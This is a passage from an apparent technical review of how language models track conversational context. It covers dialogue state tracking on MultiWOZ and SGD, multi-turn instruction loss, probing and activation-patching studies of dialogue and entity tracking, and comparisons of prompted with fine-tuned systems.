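Disagreement between annotators can't explain every low score, though, because they agreed almost perfectly on GENTLE, where GPT-5-mini did worst. Most of the kappa values also measure agreement on each corpus's original labels, which are often finer than the 17 merged ones. Annotators who confused two fine labels may still have agreed once the organisers merged them, so the ceiling for the 17 labels is probably higher than the published figures suggest.

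Li and Carenini had no human scores on the benchmark and acknowledge that annotator agreement is an imperfect substitute. A benchmark builder can measure the ceiling by having two people label a few hundred pairs, using the same labels, definitions and amount of context as the model. Their scores against the gold labels show how much of the annotation a reader can recover from the prompt. If they score 60%, a model at 57% has done nearly as well as the test allows.

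## Tracking what a user wants in a dialogue

A booking service has to turn what its customers say into a search that a database can run. Dialogue state tracking is the task of updating the slot-value pairs that describe a customer's request, such as a departure time of 9:00, after every user turn. Researchers call a system that does this a tracker. If the tracker records a wrong value, the service may send a taxi at the wrong time.

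### Five turns of one conversation

In this invented conversation, a visitor plans an evening with the help of a booking system.

| Turn | System | User | Change to the dialogue state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How can I help? | I need a cheap restaurant in the centre. | restaurant price = cheap, restaurant area = centre |
| 2 | What kind of food would you like? | Any kind is fine. | restaurant food = don't care |
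| 3 | The Lantern would suit you. | Perfect. Is there a museum in the same area? | restaurant name = The Lantern, attraction type = museum, attraction area = centre |
| 4 | Yes, the City Museum. | Then I need a taxi from there to the restaurant at six. | taxi departure = City Museum, taxi destination = The Lantern, taxi time = 18:00 |
| 5 | A taxi at six, then? | Make it seven. | taxi time = 19:00 |

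A tracker needs the earlier lines to handle every turn except turn 1. In turn 2, "don't care" is a value for the food slot. If the slot were empty, the system would still have to ask about food, but after "don't care" it should stop asking and search every cuisine.

Turn 3 refers to an earlier value without repeating it, so the tracker has to find "centre" two turns back and copy it from the restaurant domain to the attraction domain. A domain is a subject such as restaurants or taxis, with its own slots. In turn 4, the tracker has to work out what "there" and "the restaurant" refer to. In turn 5, "seven" could be a time or a number of passengers, and only the system's question shows which. The tracker must then replace the old time and keep the other eight values.

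### MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset

MultiWOZ, published in 2018, is one of the most widely used datasets for this task. "WOZ" stands for "Wizard of Oz", a way of collecting conversations in which one person plays the user and another plays the system. Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAINSTOD*, count 10,433 dialogues of about seven turns each, across seven domains.

The original labels contained many mistakes. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), version 2.1 corrected labels in more than 40% of the turns and fixed 146 utterances. Version 2.2 corrected further errors, and version 2.4 revised version 2.1 to make evaluation fairer.

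Scores on different versions of the dataset are not comparable. In results that Teng and colleagues compiled, the tracker CHAN scores 52.7% on version 2.0 and 58.6% on 2.1, while another tracker, DSTQA, falls from 51.4% to 49.7%. CHAN's lead is therefore about 1 point on version 2.0 and 9 points on 2.1.

The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) tests whether a tracker can handle services it has never seen. Each service has a schema that describes the service and its slots in words and lists the permitted values for some slots. *PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports 16,142 training dialogues covering 26 services and 4,201 test dialogues covering 21. About 77% of the test dialogues involve a service that is absent from the training data, so a tracker can't rely on memorised slot names. However, most researchers who use SGD or MultiWOZ tell the tracker which service's schema applies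 at each turn, which a real assistant would have to work out itself.

### Joint goal accuracy

Joint goal accuracy is the share of user turns at which the predicted state exactly matches the gold state. *Beyond More Context* (2025) reports it alongside average goal accuracy, the share of filled slots that are correct at each turn, averaged over the turns.

Suppose a tracker handles the conversation above perfectly except for "Any kind is fine". It leaves the food slot empty from turn 2 onward.

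| Turn | Slots in the gold state | Slots right | Whole state right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | no |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | no |

Joint goal accuracy is 1/5, or 20%, and average goal accuracy is 86%. Average goal accuracy better reflects how much the tracker understood, but it is often so high for every system that it hardly distinguishes them, so *Beyond More Context* mainly analyses joint goal accuracy.

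Joint goal accuracy depends on when an error occurs but not on how much harm it does. If the tracker gets everything right until turn 5 and then misses the change to seven o'clock, it scores 80%, although the taxi will come an hour early. The missing "don't care" lowers the score by 80 points but may not change the booking.

Some researchers compute the score for each domain separately and average the results. If the scorer counts each domain from the turn where it first appears, the tracker with the empty food slot gets 20% for restaurants and 100% for both attractions and taxis, an average of 73%. Readers comparing published scores need to check which version the researchers used.

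Another weakness concerns trackers that work out the whole state afresh at every turn. Such a tracker might miss the food at turn 2 and fill it in at turn 3, which would raise its score to 80%. Coca and colleagues object that in a live conversation the early error would already have changed what the system said next. Their stricter metric counts a turn only if the state was also right at every earlier turn of the same task. If the whole conversation is one task, this tracker would score 20%. On SGD, the tracker SDT-Seq beats Coca and colleagues' tracker on ordinary joint goal accuracy, 82.7% to 82.2%, but loses on the stricter metric, 74.2% to 78.4%.

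### Which earlier state the tracker sees

A tracker that writes only the changes to the dialogue state, as in the prompt by Zhu and colleagues, can start each turn from the gold state or from its own earlier output. Starting from the gold state tests only how well it interprets the new turn, while starting from its own output shows how it would perform in use.

A model can score much lower when its context contains its own results from earlier turns instead of the gold ones. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on five dialogue datasets and tested it on a sixth, MultiWOZ 2.1. Joint goal accuracy was 63.0% with gold results from earlier turns and 26.9% with the model's own.

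Errors carried over from earlier turns account for most of the drop. If a tracker handles each turn correctly with probability 0.63 and never repairs a mistake, the chance that its state is still right after *t* turns is 0.63 to the power *t*. The average over seven turns is 23%, close to the model's 26.9%. Reporting both scores therefore shows whether a weak tracker misreads individual turns or mostly carries old errors forward.

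Even the second condition differs from a live conversation, because the user's lines come from a recording. The user carries on as if the system had understood, which makes the test easier, but never corrects a mistake by saying something like "No, I told you seven," which makes it harder.

### From prompts to function calls and code

Early trackers were models trained specifically for the task. On MultiWOZ 2.1, the better ones score between 55% and 61%. The best of them, DSS-DST, needs a list of every possible value for every slot. In 2023, Heck and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could track dialogue states without any training dialogues, using a prompt that contained instructions, slot definitions and the conversation.

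Other researchers changed the format of the model's output. A 2022 system expressed changes to the state as database queries, one from 2023 wrote code, and two from 2024 used function calls. In a function call, the service is a function and the slots are its arguments, so turn 4 might become `book_taxi(departure="City Museum", destination="The Lantern", time="18:00")`. Chat models already learn this format to use software tools.

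Training still gives better results in recent comparisons. *GEM* (2026) uses a router to choose between a network that represents the structure of the dialogue and a small fine-tuned language model. For difficult values, it also calls an agent that reasons step by step. The table shows its joint goal accuracy alongside some of the other results.

| Tracker | Test set | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
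| Llama 2, fine-tuned on MultiWOZ only | MultiWOZ 2.1 | 56.7% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned by Teng and colleagues on 11 datasets | MultiWOZ 2.1 | 58.7% |
| Best language model used end to end, in the *GEM* comparison | MultiWOZ 2.2 | 38.4% |
| *GEM* | MultiWOZ 2.2 | 65.2% |
| Code-writing tracker by Coca and colleagues, 780 million parameters | SGD | 82.2% |
| LDST, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters | SGD | 84.5% |

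LDST's score comes from its developers' own scoring script, not SGD's official one, so its lead of 2.3 points is uncertain.

Teng and colleagues call their method schema-aware instruction tuning. Each training conversation begins with instructions that list the steps for that dataset, such as naming the domain, tracking the state and replying. Once the model names the domain, the software inserts that domain's slots and permitted values into the context. On the unseen MultiWOZ data, training without the schemas cut joint goal accuracy from 26.9% to 7.1%, and training without the instructions cut it to 14.8%. The schemas matter much less when the model trains on MultiWOZ itself. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 57.6% with them and 53.5% without.

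The tracker by Coca and colleagues writes a line of Python for each thing the user does. Simplified, the taxi request and its correction would look like this:

```
x1 = book_taxi(departure="City Museum", destination="The Lantern", time="18:00")
x1.time = "19:00"
```

The second line changes only one value, so the model can't drop the destination while recopying it. The software runs each line and checks the result. If the code contains a slot that the service doesn't have, such as `to_city`, a second model picks the closest real one from a list. If the system asked for a date and the code contains none, the tracker answers a direct question about the date and adds it. Without these two checks, accuracy was about 8 points lower.

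Carrying values over is still difficult. In one car rental service, the tracker got the search for available cars right 90% of the time but the reservation only 26%, because it often failed to copy details from the search. In a messaging service, it filled "location" with a city where the service needed an address, because "location" had always meant a city in its training data.

### A second speaker

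MultiWOZ dialogues have only one user, though people often plan an evening together. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, added a second user to version 2.1. At each turn, a language model chose a type of remark for that user, such as a statement, a request, a promise or a greeting, and then wrote it. They used another prompt to check that the remark was coherent and introduced no new slot values, and left the remark out after repeated failures. The gold state stayed the same, so a perfect tracker would score equally well on both versions.

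They tested five models from 2024 with a prompt based on Heck and colleagues' method. The scores are averages over five domains.

| Model | One user | Change with a second user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | −3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 43.5% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.0% | −1.1 |

Song and colleagues call the drop substantial and stress that the strongest models lose the most, but those models also started with the highest scores. GPT-4o lost 6% of its original score and Gemini 7%, so GPT-4o was not unusually fragile. The averaging by domain may also explain part of the difference between these scores and the 38.4% in the *GEM* comparison, which used different models and a different version of MultiWOZ.

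The second user in this test is only a distraction. Real companions disagree, and one may persuade the other to skip the museum. A harder test would include remarks that change the state only if the first user accepts them, such as "Let's have Korean", which the first user could answer with "Good idea" or "Not again".

### State accuracy and task success

A system can record the state wrongly and still give the user what they want. Researchers measure the outcome with the inform rate and the success rate. The inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable place, and the success rate is the share in which it also provides all the information the user asked for. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, when Llama 2 had to continue from its own earlier results, joint goal accuracy fell by 36 points, but the success rate fell by only 10, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

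Many state errors are harmless. The empty food slot in the invented conversation leads to the same restaurants as "don't care", and an error in the taxi slots doesn't affect the search for a museum. The success rate also covers the whole dialogue, so a system can recover from a mistake before the end, while joint goal accuracy counts every turn with a wrong state as an error.

A system can also fail when it has the correct dialogue state. Given gold states at every turn, the system trained on all 11 datasets still failed in 13% of the dialogues, because it also has to choose the right action and include the phone number or postcode that the user requested. In another run, Teng and colleagues replaced the system's earlier actions and replies with the recorded human ones. Joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.1 rose from 58.7% to 60.8%, but the success rate fell from 87.5% to 81.1%. They suggest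 that the system plans its next step around its own earlier actions, so someone else's actions disrupt the plan.

Dokme and Heck (2026) studied models that query the database directly, without writing out a dialogue state, in *Lost with a Map*. Adding a component that corrects the queries raised the share that were exactly right from 32% to 62%, but task success rose only from 27% to 37%. A team that wants a working booking service should therefore measure completed bookings, and use state accuracy to find where failed bookings went wrong.

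### Errors in the gold labels

Joint goal accuracy is very sensitive to labeling errors because a single wrong label makes a correct prediction for the whole turn count as wrong. If each of the nine slots at the end of the invented conversation had an independent 1% chance of being mislabeled, a perfect tracker would match the gold state only 91% of the time. At 2%, the figure would be 83%.

Coca and colleagues read 173 errors that their tracker made on seven SGD services and attributed 45 of them, or 26%, to the annotation. In a travel service, they attributed 15 of 21 errors to the annotation, mostly because the gold value didn't occur in what the user had said. They had picked services with comparatively weak results, so the share may differ in the rest of the dataset.

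Other disagreements come from differing conventions. At turn 4, the visitor asks for a taxi from the City Museum. One annotator might also record the museum as the chosen attraction, and another might not. As with discourse relations, a prompted tracker can't reliably match the annotators' choice unless the prompt includes the rule. To estimate how much such disagreements affect the score, a builder can take a hundred turns where a strong model was marked wrong and have two people choose between the gold state and the model's without knowing which is which.

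### Instructions that arrive over several turns

People also give requirements bit by bit when they ask a chatbot to write a program or solve a problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took around 100 instructions for each of six tasks from existing benchmarks and split each one into short messages, which they call shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each of the others adds a detail.

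In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The melting comes last in the problem, so a model that answers too early will get three hours. It then has to change its answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw all the shards, chose the one that best fitted the conversation and revealed at most one per turn. For comparison, the models also got the original instruction in one message and, in a third condition, all the shards as a list in one message. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on every instruction. GPT-4.1's average scores, out of 100, were:

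| Task | Original instruction | Shards in one message | Shards over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when it was given in its original form. Listing the shards in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The loss occurred even though the scoring favoured the longer conversations, since a model could answer after every message and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

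Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, the study compared a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score was only 16% lower over several turns than in a single message, but the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points. A test that runs each conversation once will therefore give a noisy result for any one item.

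The design leaves out much of what makes a dialogue state hard to track. The simulated user never withdraws a requirement, and the shards make sense in almost any order. The test measures whether a model can combine requirements, but gives little evidence of whether it can replace one with another, as it must at turn 5 of the taxi conversation.

In an additional experiment on four of the tasks, Laban and colleagues had the user repeat all earlier shards, either in every message or once at the end. These reminders helped only partly.

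| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Shards over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| The same, with all shards repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when it gets the list without a preceding conversation, so forgetting the user's words can't explain the difference. The conversation also contains the model's own earlier answers, many of them based on guesses about details the user hadn't given yet.

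### The model's own earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this explanation on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They first repeated the comparison between the original instruction and the shards. On a scale from 0 to 100, the loss was 13.7 points for Luna, 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. Grok scored highest on the original instructions, but Luna lost the fewest points.

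They then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, recovering about a seventh of the average loss. Scores on function calls rose by 22 points, but scores on Python functions fell by 13, presumably because an earlier draft of a program helps when the next requirement arrives. DeepSeek's overall score fell by 15 points.

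On tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed anyway, since the models gave somewhat different answers when Li and colleagues repeated a run. To check, they reran 40 Qwen3 conversations with the original replies. Replacing the replies scored 36 points higher than this rerun, but the 40 came from conversations that had gone badly, so the figure doesn't apply to conversations in general.

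The loss seems to be shrinking slowly. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the original experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found the same kind of loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could search for documents.

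Training can recover much of the performance that models lose when a problem is split across several messages. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), open models trained to handle maths problems split this way recovered 75 to 100% of the loss, although the smallest model got worse at problems given in a single message. For these models, at least, the poor scores reflected a habit that training could change, such as answering before they had all the facts.

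Combining this kind of test with state tracking can show whether a model lost track of a requirement or failed to use it. After the last message, the tester makes two copies of the conversation, then asks for the solution in one and for a list of everything the user required in the other. If the list includes the melting snowballs but the model still answers "three hours", the model tracked the requirement but didn't use it in the solution.

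## Reading context from a model's internal activations

Suppose a customer asks for a cheap restaurant in the centre and a booking assistant searches the whole city. The model may not have represented the location when it wrote the search, or it may have represented it but left it out. Both failures get the same score, but they need different fixes. Asking the model afterwards to list the customer's requirements doesn't show which one occurred, because the model may pick up the location from the conversation only when asked. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer.

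### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these numbers. To build one that detects whether the customer has named an area, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on dialogues with gold states, without changing its weights.
2. Choose a layer and a token, such as the last token before the model writes its search, and save the activations there. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, that is 3,584 numbers per turn.
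3. Fit one weight for each number, plus a constant. With activations *h*, weights *w* and constant *b*, the probe's probability that the area slot is filled is 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).
4. Test the probe on dialogues that contributed no turns to its training.

Step 4 splits the data by dialogue because neighbouring turns share most of their state. A probe trained on turn 4 and tested on turn 5 of the same dialogue could score well just by recognising the conversation.

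A probe with thousands of weights can also learn accidental patterns, so its accuracy needs a baseline. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training an identical probe on random labels, with each word keeping the same label wherever it occurs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus that on this control task. A probe that scores 85% on the real task and 55% on the control is better evidence than one that scores 90% and 85%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features.

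*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example from models that track a changing state. For a task with six possible states, the researchers shuffled the labels between sequences as a control. The control probes stayed at the baseline of about 18%, while the weakest real probe reached 94%. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read activations from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful.

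Random labels don't reveal whether the test items are too easy. In 2021, researchers trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations, after a text had described pouring and draining. It got about 75% of the beakers right. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reports that the beaker was the same as at the start in 62.7% of these items. In another 24.9% it ended up empty, a state that a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" can reveal. The probe got 86.8% of these easy cases right and only 3.1% of the others.

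Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in the activations. A probe at the word "centre" will identify that word, because the model has just read it. To find out whether that information affects the search, the researcher has to change something, such as the activations, and see whether the search changes.

### Blocking and swapping information

In a causal intervention, a researcher changes part of the model's computation and observes the output. One method blocks attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. If the model no longer writes "centre" when later tokens can't attend to that word in the context, it was using the word. The researcher also blocks attention to an unrelated stretch of text of the same length, because any disturbance might damage the output.

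Another method, activation patching, swaps information. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe it for a "clean" and a "corrupted" input. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs the corrupted input again with some activations copied from the clean run. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The share of the effect that the copied activations restore is

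(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the customer wants the centre in the clean input and the north in the corrupted input. If LD is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted input and 2 after patching, the patched activations restore (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference.

### What eight models retain of a conversation

Dokme and Heck used probes and interventions on eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue. On MultiWOZ, the models write a database query such as `domain: restaurant; area: centre` without first writing out a dialogue state. The table gives the range of probe scores on MultiWOZ across the eight models.

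| What the probe reads | Where it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Active domain | just before the query | F1 0.93–0.98 |
| Which slots are filled | just before the query | F1 0.75–0.81 |
| What information the user requested | just before the query | F1 0.66–0.80 |
| Exact value | where the user said it | accuracy 0.96–0.99 |
| The same value | just before the query, three turns later | accuracy 0.18–0.31 |

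Just before a model acts, its activations show that the user has chosen an area, but usually not which one. The high score where the user said the value is unsurprising, because the word itself is there. The low score doesn't mean that the value is lost. When Dokme and Heck supplied the slot's name, so that the model had to write the value next, the same kind of probe read it with an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.94. The models seem to retrieve most values only when they are about to write them. For one Qwen model, names, times and booking numbers remained hard to read even then.

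The domain score needs some caution, because information about the domain seems to be so widespread in the activations that almost any summary of them keeps some of it. When Dokme and Heck compressed the activations to 32 numbers, compression learned from real labels gave a domain F1 of about 0.80 to 0.83, but compression learned from shuffled labels still gave 0.67 to 0.76. The gap was larger for filled slots, at 0.39 to 0.45 with real labels and 0.22 to 0.30 with shuffled labels.

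When a user changes a value, the old one can still be read from the model's activations. In 304 such changes from Schema-Guided Dialogue, probes choosing between the old and new values identified the old one at its own mention 87 to 90% of the time, and the new one at its mention 89 to 94% of the time. But just before the model acts, a probe for which value was current was right only 48 to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

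The models could do better than that probe. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values but ended with different cues, so that a different value was current in each. The largest Llama model chose the correct value in 84% of the dialogues, while a probe on its activations did so in only 54%. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information. More complex probes, tried on four of the models, did no better.

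### Old values still affect the output

Dokme and Heck then blocked attention to the words where the user had stated a value. This reduced the share of cases in which the models chose the right value from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other stretches of the same length changed that share by less than one percentage point. When the researchers replaced the activations at the words stating the value with activations for another value, the models produced that other value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%.

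One experiment used 214 pairs of dialogues to test whether a withdrawn value still has an effect. In each pair, the user asks for one value, such as a cheap restaurant, and later suggests another. In the last line, the user either confirms the change or tells the system to ignore it. The original request has the same wording and position in both versions. Hiding this request lowered the log-probability advantage of the first value by an average of 14.7 when that value was still valid and 6.3 when the user had replaced it, so a withdrawn request kept a little under half its influence.

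Right after a real change of mind, all eight models relied more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, the two mattered about equally in four models, and the old mention mattered more in the other four. These models may still have been using the new value, because later turns may repeat it and the intervention hid only the original mentions.

### Sorting the failures

Dokme and Heck used these measurements to sort natural errors in which a query left out something the user had asked for. They checked whether the probe found the slot active. Then they supplied the slot's name and compared the probability of the right value with that of its strongest rival. If the missing requirement is "centre", the labels work like this:

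- Structure: the probe finds no sign that the area slot should be filled.
- Binding: the slot is active, but the model finds another value, such as "north", more probable than "centre".
- Deployment: the slot is active and the model doesn't prefer another value, yet the query has no area.

They called the remaining cases ambiguous. To test whether the labels predicted anything, they added only the missing slot's name to the query and let the model write the value. The table shows how often this repaired the omission.

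| Label | Cases, Qwen 7B | Repaired | Cases, Llama 8B | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 48% | 152 | 13% |
| Binding | 38 | 13% | 28 | 4% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93% | 72 | 49% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55% | 113 | 13% |

In all six models given this test, adding the slot's name repaired deployment omissions more often than structure omissions. Dokme and Heck acknowledge that this is partly a result of how the labels are assigned, because supplying the slot's name is one of the steps. The labels also don't describe separate mechanisms. Adding the slot's name repaired nearly half of Qwen's structure omissions, so in those cases the value must still have been available from the conversation.

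A more direct test used queries that contained a value the user had already replaced. In Qwen 7B, hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors, while hiding a random stretch of text corrected 3. In Llama 8B, hiding the old mention corrected 47 of 121 errors, and hiding a random stretch corrected 8. Old values therefore cause some of these errors, but the researchers had to know in advance which mention to hide, so this isn't yet a method for fixing a live system.

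### Correcting the query

The correction that works edits the query and leaves the activations unchanged. A probe estimates the probability that each slot should be filled. The software adds a missing slot if the probability is above 0.70 and removes one if it is below 0.50, unless the user's words still support it. It uses fixed rules to extract values from the user's lines and checks that the database accepts them.

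This correction raised the share of exactly correct queries from 0.318 to 0.621, as mentioned in the previous section, in 1,000 simulated conversations with each of five models. Prompting the models to write out the full dialogue state, with ten worked examples, gave 0.393, and a small fine-tuned tracker gave 0.549. The tracker also introduced errors into about 35% of the queries that had been right, compared with 3.5% for the correction.

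About 40% of the improvement has little to do with context, since deleting values that the database didn't accept was enough to raise the score to 0.445. The probe also contributes, because replacing its output with output from other conversations gave clearly worse results on the two models tested. As expected from the sorting of failures, the correction repaired 83% of deployment omissions but only 13% of binding ones.

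These results also partly explain the earlier gap between correct queries and completed tasks. Even with nearly perfect queries built from the gold state, these systems completed only 42% of the tasks, so most of their remaining failures did not come from the queries. Every simulated user also had a goal in a single domain. On 4,490 turns written by people, exact accuracy rose from 0.168 to 0.326. The software reads only the user's lines, so it misses a restaurant that the system proposes and the user accepts with "book it". It would miss the Lantern in the restaurant phone call for the same reason.

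### Following objects through a text

Entity tracking means following how the things in a text change. To test it, Kim and Schuster described seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, then gave up to 12 instructions to add, remove or move objects. The model then had to list everything in one box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Only GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on code, tracked the changes. After seven changes to a box, the GPT-3.5 model they studied most still listed its contents exactly right more than a quarter of the time. The follow-up *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) also linked training on code to this ability.

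Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories instead and asked where an object ended up. People chose the right place 79% of the time. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters already matched them, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. In these stories, a model can often find the object by looking for its latest move, whereas listing a box's contents in the boxes task means combining several moves. A weakness of the comparison with people, which Kim and Schuster had foreseen, is that a model can look back at every word, while the participants had 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer.

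None of these scores shows how a model tracks entities. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, while it worked on the boxes task. Just before the answer, probes for the box named in the question reached nearly 90% accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently collects what it needs once the question names a box, much as the dialogue models did with slot values, rather than updating a full record of the boxes as it reads.

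*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes an account of how a model retrieves what characters in a story believe. The model marks each character, object and state by its order of appearance. It then uses the marks of a character and an object to find the mark of the matching state, and uses that mark to find the word for the answer.

Tang and colleagues also found information that probes could read but the model didn't use. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal at both "jar" and the box number, and more accurately at the number. Erasing this signal at the number had no effect on the removal, but erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again. The signal the model uses is attached to the object and doesn't depend on the box.

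If so, the model should make mistakes that the original boxes task could not reveal, because each object in that task occurs only once. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three situations where such mistakes should occur. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
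| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The pill items are the clearest evidence, because in the hat items a person might also assume that the writer had named the wrong box. Erasing the removal signal corrected about three quarters of the pill errors in both models, but only 24% of CodeLlama's errors on the peach items, which also require getting the order of events right.

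### Circuits for discourse relations

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) looked for circuits that handle discourse relations in GPT-2 medium. The prompt gives two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and the model has to complete "Bob is hungry, so". Replacing "so" with "but" changes the correct ending. Miao and Kan patched activations from one version of the prompt into the other and approximated the effect of each connection.

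About 0.2% of the model's connections restored roughly 90% of its preference for the right ending. Randomly chosen sets of similar size restored almost nothing. A circuit for a different task, working out who receives an object, levelled off at about 50%, so much of the effect isn't specific to discourse. Circuits found with Penn Discourse Treebank relations also worked on data from rhetorical structure theory and, less well, on data from segmented discourse representation theory, which comes from board-game chat.

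Miao and Kan suggest that the model may represent relations in a way that these frameworks share, but some of the transfer could have a simpler explanation. They mapped the other frameworks' relations onto those of the Penn Discourse Treebank and drew the contrasting connectives from the same list, so the circuits may partly be for words like "so" and "however". The task also always supplies the connective, so it can't show how a model infers an unstated relation, such as the reason in "Yes, but for Saturday instead. She works late on Fridays." The researchers had to fine-tune GPT-2 on the task first, and it still got only about 80% right.

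### Using the findings without access to activations

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models, which include the strongest ones of late 2026. The experiments described here used open models from 2025 or earlier and mostly short English texts, so they give little evidence about novels or Chinese zero pronouns. The causes of failure also vary between models of similar size. Deployment accounted for 55% of the omissions in one OLMo model and 11% in a Mistral model, so a diagnosis from one model shouldn't guide repairs to another.

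The tests from this work are easier to transfer because anyone can give a closed model two objects with the same name and remove one, or write two conversations that differ only in whether the user confirms or cancels a change. Scoring the conversations in pairs matters. Dokme and Heck's smallest Qwen model was right in 43% of single conversations but only 3% of pairs, so it almost never changed its answer correctly when the last line changed.

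## Comparing prompted and fine-tuned systems

Fine-tuned systems beat prompted ones in most published comparisons on coreference, discourse relations and dialogue state. This may be because the prompted model cannot use the context, because the fine-tuned system has learned the habits of one group of annotators, or because the two systems were tested under different conditions. A test builder needs to know which explanation applies before reporting that a model lacks an ability.

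### Four tasks in one study

Zhu and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned systems on all four phenomena. They prompted four OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, three LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion, and GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are out of date.

The comparison systems were SpanBERT for coreference, a small T5 model for dialogue state and a 2023 classifier for discourse relations. For query rewriting, the researchers themselves trained a larger T5 model on each dataset.

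| Test | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, accuracy | 86.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 | – |
| OntoNotes coreference, CoNLL F1 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |
| MultiWOZ dialogue state, joint goal accuracy | 32.3 | 42.2 | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| Penn Discourse Treebank, implicit relations, accuracy | 17.2 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| QReCC query rewriting, BLEU | 28.2 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
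| GECOR query rewriting, BLEU | 53.3 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 82.6 |

(The three parts of the fine-tuned coreference score average about 75, not 76.0, so one of the published figures contains a slip.)

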